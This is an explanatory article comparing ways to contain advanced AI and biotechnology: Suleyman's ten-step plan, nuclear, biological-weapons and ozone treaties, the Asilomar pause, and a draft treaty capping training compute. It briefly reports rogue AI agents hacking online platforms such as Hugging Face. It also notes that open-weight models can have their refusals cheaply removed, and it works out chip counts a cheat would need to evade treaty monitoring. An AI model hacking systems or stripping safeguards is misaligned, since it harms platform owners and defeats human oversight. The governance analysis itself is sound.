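# Containing powerful technologies: international agreements, technical safeguards, distributed power and audits compared

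## What does it mean to contain a technology?

Containing a technology means keeping it under human control as it spreads, by limiting who can get it, what they can do with it, or how much damage follows when something goes wrong. Containment matters most for advanced artificial intelligence and biotechnology, since both are useful to nearly everyone and could let a few people do great harm. Proposals for containing them are of four kinds. International coordination relies on agreements between governments. Technical safeguards are controls built into products and services, such as an AI model's refusal to help with weapons or a DNA supplier's checks on its orders. In audits, independent examiners go into companies with access to information the public does not have. Distributed power means spreading capability widely rather than restricting it, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers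 and no single government or company holds them all.

This sense of "containment" comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A fuller definition from the book, which P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* reproduces, extends that ability to every stage of development and deployment and adds the purpose of steering a technology so that its harms do not outweigh its benefits.

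AI researchers also use "containment" in a much narrower sense, to mean sealing a single model inside a test environment with no route to the internet while they study it. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, sets that meaning aside. He writes that a few things, such as rogue AI malware and an engineered pathogen, do need to be sealed off, but the general aim is to keep a technology safe while people go on using it. He took the word from the American diplomat George Kennan's Cold War strategy against the Soviet Union, but his version has no adversary and seeks a balance between people and their tools.

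Containment is also different from a ban. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that moratoriums would hold, because no state or company is likely to give up such valuable technology on its own. They also think a society that stops inventing eventually loses the means to solve its problems. But the distinction is less clear than they suggest. Being able to close down a technology means being able to ban it, and banning one use, such as AI help with biological weapons, is an ordinary tool of containment.

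### How AI models and DNA reach their users

A frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct fragment would have received a higher probability. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The effort is usually measured as compute, counted in either chips or arithmetic operations. According to Suleyman, compute for large models grew by a factor of a billion over the decade to 2024.

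A second stage uses narrower material. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards it for responses that graders prefer or code that passes its tests. Most refusals come from this stage. Without it, a model will continue a text about poisons as fluently as one about a harmless subject.

The developer then tests the model and releases it, and the method of release matters a great deal for containment. Many leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets the companies watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight release publishes the weights. Anyone with adequate hardware can then run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and the developer cannot recall it.

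DNA also exists as both a file and a physical product. The molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T, and a DNA sequence is the order of those letters. To order a gene, a researcher pastes its sequence into a supplier's website. The supplier's machines build short strands one letter at a time, staff or robots join them into longer pieces, and a tube of DNA arrives by post days or weeks later. Many suppliers check the sequence and the customer for danger before they start, a practice called synthesis screening. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, where no supplier sees each order unless the machine has a built-in check.

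Suleyman and Bhaskar say such a machine costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. They also recount a seminar at which an unnamed professor argued that a single person today could probably kill a billion people, using a home synthesiser and perhaps some mail-order DNA. This is one expert's opinion, reported second-hand, and it skips over the laboratory skill needed to turn DNA into something that infects cells, let alone something that spreads between people.

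Nearly all of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A vaccine developer and an attacker may want the same viral gene. An AI model that finds software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who use them to break in. Suleyman and Bhaskar prefer the stronger word "omni-use" because they think AI and synthetic biology have so many applications that "dual" understates the problem.

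### What makes a technology containable

Omni-use is one of four features that, in the book's account, make these technologies unusually hard to contain. The others are asymmetry (a small group can have an impact far out of proportion to its size), hyper-evolution (the technology improves faster than rules do) and autonomy (systems act with less and less human direction). Asymmetry is also the worry behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. These features explain much of why an uncontained technology would be dangerous, but they are less useful to a regulator deciding which part of it to control. Simpler properties matter more for that decision: scarce materials, cost, visibility, the number of capable actors, and how easily the technology can be copied.

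| | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights | A DNA sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Weapons typically need uranium enriched from 0.7% to around 90% of one isotope | Advanced factories and tools from a handful of firms | None beyond a storage drive | None as text; making the molecule takes special chemicals and equipment |
| Cost | A national programme | Tens of thousands of dollars a chip, billions for a frontier cluster | Very high to train, almost nothing to copy | Free to read if public, cents per letter to make |
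| Visibility | Large plants, unusual purchases, traces that inspectors can sample | Data centres are conspicuous, single chips are not | Almost none | Almost none until someone places an order |
| Capable actors | Around a dozen states enrich | Few firms make them, thousands buy them | Few firms train frontier models, many people could run a leaked one | Thousands of laboratories can order DNA, far fewer can make a virus from it |
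| Copying | Impossible: each kilogram needs its own enrichment | Needs a chip factory | Perfect and quick | Perfect as text, and living cells copy the molecule |

Uranium is the easiest of the four to contain, and even there the success is incomplete. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons at best a partial exception to the rule that technologies spread. He points to the thousands of warheads still in service and to nuclear material that disappeared from a US government employee's car in 2017. (How much credit the nuclear and biological treaties deserve is a separate matter.)

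Chips come closest to uranium. In the simplified supply chain in Gervet's reading notes on the book, Nvidia sells the chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the equipment. Google and several Chinese firms also design AI chips, but each step is still a chokepoint that governments can watch or restrict because few suppliers control it. Unlike weapons-grade uranium, though, chips have a mass market. Chipmakers want to sell as many as they can, and most of their customers are doing nothing alarming.

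Weights and sequences are harder to contain because they are information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A company can therefore spend a fortune training a model and lose control of it in a single theft. Viral genomes are smaller still, mostly a few thousand to a few hundred thousand letters, and public databases already hold those of many dangerous viruses, which no policy can make secret again.

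Viruses are also hard to contain because they need only hosts to spread. AI mostly lacks this difficulty, at least for now, because a stolen model needs chips to run on, and a large one needs a lot of them.

Control over information therefore has to work largely through the nearest physical step: the chips that train and run a model, or the company or machine that turns a sequence into a molecule. How much that control burdens everyone else depends on how general the technology is. survival8 (2026), a blog that summarizes the book's thirteenth chapter, contrasts a nuclear weapon, which is specific, with a computer, which people can use for almost anything. Limiting nuclear weapons inconveniences very few people, while a limit on computers falls mainly on people who meant no harm and who will lobby against it, often with good reason.

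### The ten steps

The plan in *The Coming Wave* works outwards from code and DNA to treaties and public opinion. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), go through it in a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*. In brief, the steps are these:

1. Technical safety: governments and companies pay for far more research on AI safety and biosafety, on the model of the Apollo programme.
2. Audits: outsiders check that safety measures work as their makers intend.
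3. Choke points: governments use bottlenecks in supply, perhaps through export controls, to slow development and buy time for regulators and defences.
4. Makers: critics of the technology join in building it, so that controls go in from the start.
5. Businesses: companies adopt legal and financial structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states build technology themselves, hire people who understand it, and regulate it. Axios' *AI needs a "containment" plan* (2023) reports that Suleyman wants governments to license powerful AI systems.
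7. Alliances: countries negotiate this generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty, with common limits.
8. Culture: developers admit failures openly and pass on the lessons quickly.
9. Movements: the public puts pressure on everyone else in the list.
10. Coherence: the other steps support one another and leave no gaps between them.

Technical safety and makers belong with technical safeguards, and the audit step belongs with audits. Alliances are a form of international coordination, and choke points mostly are too, because an export control fails if another supplying country ignores it. Government belongs with both audits and international coordination, because a licensing office needs audits to know what it is licensing, and national rules can be evaded unless other countries adopt similar ones. Gervet lists the screening of all synthetic DNA under the book's audit step, but it fits better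 with technical safeguards because it stops dangerous orders rather than examining a company.

Business incentives, culture and public movements fit none of the four approaches. They might make a company or government willing to adopt controls, which matters, but they do not control anything themselves. Coherence is a requirement for the whole plan.

Suleyman deliberately leaves distributed power out of his steps. He describes a "narrow path" between two disasters: a surveillance state created in the name of safety, and a catastrophe caused by unrestricted access to technology. In a passage that P2P Foundation quotes, he accepts that limiting the spread of technology means real censorship, possibly across borders, and says he is not always sure where the balance lies. But he concludes that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path". In Rob Wiblin's interview *Mustafa Suleyman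 on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), he added that he had no objection to the open models of the day. He was concerned about models 100 to 10,000 times larger, which he expected soon and thought could give individuals the reach of organisations or even states.

### What Suleyman has said since 2025

In the same interview, Suleyman called the obsession with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a huge distraction from the real debate. He said many people in policy circles heard such talk as pure speculation and stopped listening, and he advised anyone trying to persuade them to focus on misuse. According to the summary published with the interview, he expected AI that pursues its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years. His views have since changed considerably, and quickly.

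By November 2025 Suleyman was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he uses "containment" to mean securing and controlling an AI system, and pairs it with alignment, which he describes as making the system care enough about people not to harm them. In 2023 he had applied the word mainly to the spread of a technology through society, but here he is concerned with the behaviour of the system itself. He argues that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep self-improving systems contained and aligned forever, and says he has met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do this. He suggests building systems for particular fields such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy, since these should be easier to control.

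LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development* reports that in January 2026 Suleyman wanted containment to come before full alignment. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he treats containment and alignment as "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools. Herrera (2026), in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety*, quotes him asking leading laboratories in September 2026 to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. He also named four obstacles to placing evaluators inside companies: finding someone neutral, defining the job, agreeing on a start date and settling the details with regulators.

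Suleyman was bluntest in a December interview, saying, "If we can't align it, we should not build it," and adding that companies should stop entirely in that case, according to International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026). The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he called for more safeguards and restrictions on models in the same interview. This goes further than the book, which described moratoriums as unlikely. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, still calls a pause "infeasible", though he wants to slow down. Suleyman's rule applies only if someone decides that a model cannot be aligned, and at present that decision usually falls to the company that has just paid to build it.

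### The critics and his answers

Wiblin put it to Suleyman that he was urging delay while his company at the time, Inflection AI, planned a training run 10 to 100 times larger than the one behind GPT-4. Suleyman answered that the danger lay in the proliferation of power and that a training run of that size was safe in itself. He also argued that others would build such models whether or not he did, and that taking part gave him a say in the rules. A reader commenting on the interview found this weak, because only four or five companies were in the race and a chief executive could at least try to get them to slow down together. Suleyman conceded much of that when he called for coordination in 2026. He still has a conflict of interest, as Abhijith (2026) notes in *Really, really nervous* that he now describes AI improving AI as a dangerous capability while Microsoft continues to work towards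 frontier models.

Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* have mostly criticized its plan. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), writing in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, think Suleyman has the problem right but puts too much faith in the nation-state. They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no state can contain those advances alone, and states will have to give up some sovereignty to contain them together. Suleyman can fairly reply that treaties are the seventh of his steps and that his 2024 essay asks for international cooperation as well as national law. He also wants strong states because somebody has to restrain bad actors, and he told Wiblin that a powerful state under constraints does this well. The two sides still disagree about sovereignty, since Suleyman wants states to make agreements while his reviewers want states to hold less power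 than they do now.

Mitcham and Fuchs are more pessimistic than either. They ask whether any conceivable nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world. If none could, ceding sovereignty will not help, because there is nobody competent to cede it to. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* also says that political inertia and geopolitics may defeat the plan. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how much of the dangerous activity has to happen in visible places such as large data centres, which is both a technical and a political question.

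Worley, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the US Air Force's university press, makes a different complaint, that the book exaggerates the threat. He writes that it dwells on worst cases, gives little attention to the possibility that societies will adapt gradually, and covers synthetic biology thinly even though it is one of the book's two central technologies. Suleyman anticipated this reaction and calls it "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from conclusions that are too dark to face. He says he was guilty of it himself.

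This is a poor answer. The diagnosis may explain why somebody rejects a warning, but it applies equally well when the warning is false. Events support him better than this answer does, at least on AI. The book expected AI to reach human level across a very wide range of tasks within about three years, a prediction that sounded rash in 2023 but no longer does. Herrera reports that groups of rogue AI agents have hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. No comparable event supports the professor's warning of a billion deaths caused from a garage, and Worley's complaint still has some force on biology.

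The last objection is that the steps are out of reach. Worley calls most of them grandiose, given the cost and bureaucracy involved. Mitcham and Fuchs single out the Apollo comparison, using the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Apollo had a fixed target, and everyone could see when the astronauts had reached it. An international AI safety programme would have neither advantage, even with unlimited money.

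Suleyman barely disputes this. When Wiblin raised the control of open models, Suleyman repeated a critic's comparison with trying to stop rain by catching it in one's hands, called it "spot on", and said the conversation was necessary anyway. In his 2024 essay, he grants that none of the steps will be easy and describes containment as a first step, not a final answer. He ends the book's opening chapter by saying that containment looks impossible but must be possible. This is an argument from need, which doesn't show that containment is feasible. A smaller claim that Mitcham and Fuchs quote from the book is easier to defend. It holds that the wave of new technology can be slowed "at least for some period of time and in some areas", which, unlike the larger claim, can be checked against what happened to earlier technologies.

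## Have dangerous technologies been contained before?

Governments and scientists have contained several dangerous technologies, though never completely. Nine states hold nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. Factories have almost stopped making the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. In 1974 biologists put off some genetic experiments until they had agreed how to do them safely. Biological weapons have the worst record of the four. A treaty banned them in 1975, but the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

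### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed very strict international controls in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each government reasonably feared moving first, because it would have no protection if the other backed out. The plan stalled in the UN Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

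The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires much less. The five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that, unless diplomacy succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were about seven, and Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

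It is hard to say how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did to keep the number of nuclear powers below early forecasts. Many of the countries once listed as likely nuclear powers, such as West Germany and Japan, had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to protect them. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to drop secret weapons programmes, and suppliers restricted exports of the necessary equipment. The forecasts were also based largely on which countries could build a bomb, and far fewer wanted one. The treaty probably still helped, because it gave each government some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs either.

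### How nuclear inspections work

That assurance comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Article 3 of the treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Safeguards, as the IAEA defines them, are technical measures for checking that nobody misuses civilian plants or diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses. IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle, which in practice goes roughly like this:

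1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and its nuclear material. Each facility files an itemized list giving the type, quantity, form and location of everything it holds.
2. Inspectors visit and compare the building with the declared design, in case someone has added a pipe or a room that would allow a different use.
3. They check the facility's books against the state's reports and then against the material itself. IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens this to a bank audit. Inspectors count items, weigh them, scan them with radiation detectors and send small samples to a laboratory.
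4. They leave seals and cameras behind. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows that somebody has.
5. They look for activities the state has not declared. Inspectors collect environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. Where a state has accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, they can also visit extra locations, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains.
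6. Analysts compare all this with news reports, trade data and scientific papers, and the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits the system's success to this last comparison. A state that wants to cheat has to keep its own reports, the inspectors' measurements and the public record consistent with one another.

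The accounting in step 3 rests on a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and ends with 542, then 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats that amount as enough for one bomb. But measurements are never exact. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1% error on that is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone cannot rule out a theft at such plants, so the seals and cameras are very important.

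Nuclear safeguards take a large but not enormous amount of work. The American Nuclear Society's figures for one year list 1,314 facilities and other locations under safeguards, 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras, and 3,011 inspections and other field checks. That is an average of a little over two visits per site.

### Where the inspections failed

Iraq exposed the biggest weakness in nuclear inspections. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings there and at secret plants elsewhere, which the inspectors had no practical way to visit. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, but it binds only states that accept it.

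In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused further access, threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then froze its programme under a deal with the United States. In 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and it then left the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, readmitted inspectors in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. Since then, according to Georgia Tech, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings. Once a seal is broken or a camera removed, inspectors cannot reconstruct what happened while the site was unmonitored.

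After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, the IAEA lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

The IAEA can catch a country cheating at a declared nuclear site and has a fair chance of noticing a secret site, but it cannot stop either itself. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members often disagree about the country in question.

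### The arsenals that already exist

Safeguards do not limit the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest arsenals, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but describes little agreement on what should come next. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that by August nuclear-armed states were still resisting disarmament commitments and spending more on their arsenals.

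On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, notes that this promise is the only new part of their statement. He proposes that all three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The pledge would require no cuts, because they are already under that number, and no inspections, because satellites can count missiles and bombers. Lewis acknowledges that it would leave warheads unlimited and defends it mainly as a way to buy time. Even this pledge may be difficult to secure, because China has resisted a three-way treaty. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) cites China's smaller arsenal as a reason.

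### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban, AI Is Exposing The*. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto.

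The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections partly because of when governments wrote it. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it believed it hardly needed them when it had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union had long refused foreign inspectors. Governments thought a ban without inspections was better than no ban, and they did not consider the weapons important enough to argue over.

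The other part is technical. The convention bans purposes more than objects. A member may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, and the fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon. Inspectors can't track microbes by quantity as they track uranium, because a few cells in a vial can become kilograms within days. This makes inspection harder, though not necessarily impossible.

 Chemical plants are dual-use as well, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has sent inspectors into them since 1997.

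The Biological Weapons Convention had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Shortly after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. American agencies suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it. A defector provided firm information about the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

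Inspections might not have been enough either. British and American experts who toured Biopreparat sites in 1991 saw much that alarmed them, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for most of it and had cleaned up before the visit.

Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that included declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets, and the talks collapsed. Members took up verification again only in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention, which covers seven topics and decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions.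 The United States has also questioned wording on whether verification arrangements would be legally binding.

By the end of August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the unresolved text includes some of the oldest disputes. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over transfers, in which some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others insist on their right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process risked "imploding" without a deal.

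Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the final session opened on 7 December 2026 and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to reach consensus that week. Even full agreement would not create an inspectorate. The draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification might cover, including banned activities, quantities of agents and equipment. A review conference in 2027 would have to approve it first. The convention was also written decades before AI tools for biological design existed.

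CBW Events argues that critics overlook a success, since biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. As far as anyone knows, the weapons did spread less than feared. The convention's role is harder to establish, because germs are awkward weapons for most armies anyway. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them.

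### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs were gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original plan was to halve the main CFCs, and later amendments required phasing them out. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, says the protocol has eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide and calls it a notable exception among environmental treaties.

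The Montreal Protocol's design explains much of its success. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got about ten extra years and a fund to pay for new equipment. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls once it expected to sell the substitutes.

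The ban on CFCs is about as verifiable as a ban can be, because the chemicals collect in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without asking permission. Scientists can therefore check the figures that governments report. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, when official production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

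### The Asilomar moratorium

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories. The pause depended on researchers trusting one another and knowing, in most cases, who else could do the work.

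About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the recombinant DNA research they had paused under a voluntary moratorium, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller. There are no confirmed violations of the moratorium.

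The pause was a real but modest success. It lasted months, affected a small field with almost no commercial interests, and only delayed experiments that scientists fully expected to do later. The conference also left weapons off its agenda, although Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. A later case shows how easily scientists can break this kind of restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although leading scientists had called such births irresponsible. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but only after the twins had been born.

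### What treaties achieve in general

Four cases are a small and hand-picked sample. Steven Hoffman and colleagues took a much wider one in a 2022 meta-analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* carries Hoffman's account of how they did it. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. About 82 of these gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*. (Earth.Org describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.)

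Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these fields, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. They conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also found signs that treaties are less effective when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each country weakens the text, which is discouraging for 189 states working by consensus.

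*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers a plausible reason why trade agreements differ from disarmament treaties. If one country breaks a trade deal, the country it has hurt can bring a claim and withdraw concessions of its own. Disarmament treaties have no equivalent exchange, and a single violator threatens everyone at once, so they need independent inspection.

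North Korea's case suggests how this can be reconciled with the seemingly contradictory finding that oversight does nothing. Inspections revealed the violation, but the world failed to stop it. Oversight may achieve little without enforcement, but enforcers need it to know whom to punish.

The meta-analysis also has limits. It left out treaties between only two countries, such as New START and its predecessors, and it acknowledges that some treaties may lack good studies. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and child labour, it converted each result to a z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its margin of error. A z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so it is a rough guide to how much a treaty accomplished. States also choose which treaties to join and when, which makes cause and effect hard to separate even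 in a careful study.

### What the successes share

The nuclear and ozone treaties both controlled something physical that was hard to make in secret. Few suppliers could provide it, outsiders could check compliance, and a country that stayed out or cheated risked losing trade or technology. The biologists at Asilomar limited their research even though almost none of these conditions applied.

In all three cases, most participants gave up little that they badly wanted. The biologists lost some months, the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and most governments without the bomb had an ally's protection or no enemy that justified the expense. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it cheated as soon as it had signed the treaty banning them. Suleyman has doubts about moratoriums on AI because they would require participants to give up something they badly want.

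These comparisons may overstate how well treaties work. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but few remember the agreements that failed or that nobody managed to negotiate. Governments also tend to sign what they already meant to do, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Some failures stay hidden for years. Someone listing successful treaties in 1978 could easily have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because the Soviet Union's violations were still secret.

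Luck matters most in the nuclear case. In 1962 a Soviet submarine officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly opposed launching a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1983 another officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. There has been no nuclear attack in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had been the same every year, that record would rule out an annual chance above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. But a risk of 3.6% a year would make an attack about 84% likely over the next fifty years. The record is therefore compatible with a system that works well and with one that has been lucky so far.

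## How would an international agreement on advanced AI work?

An international agreement on advanced AI would probably work by controlling chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, only a few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them. Governments would limit the compute anyone may use to train a model, track the chips, and check that nobody exceeds the limit. No such treaty exists. The most complete draft comes from a research institute, and several other groups have studied how inspectors could verify one. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold a dialogue, set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and, by the American account, keep humans involved in military decisions.

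### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with today's methods. In November 2025 four of its researchers proposed a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. Governments can accept the argument without sharing MIRI's pessimism. Even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than they accept in the nuclear industry, and the limits have to come early because nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous.

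The United States and China would start the treaty and form its executive council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections. The rules would eventually have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans.

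The draft suggests these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper limit is low by current standards. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or twenty times the limit. The treaty restricts the training of new models but allows people to keep using existing ones, including GPT-4 and its successors.

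Member governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track each new one from the factory, and bring any large group into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could keep together more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or the equivalent in other chips.

Some arithmetic shows what the 16-chip rule would achieve. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. So, in seconds:

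time to reach a limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one unregistered group of that size could hardly break the ban. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so the rule does little to stop small runs from escaping monitoring. A cheat who wanted to reach 10²⁴ in three months would need about 320 chips, worth some $10 million, and a site that small could be hard to find. Twenty legal groups of 16 would also supply 320 chips, and a cheat might be able to combine them if developers learn to train efficiently over the internet.

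### The ban on research

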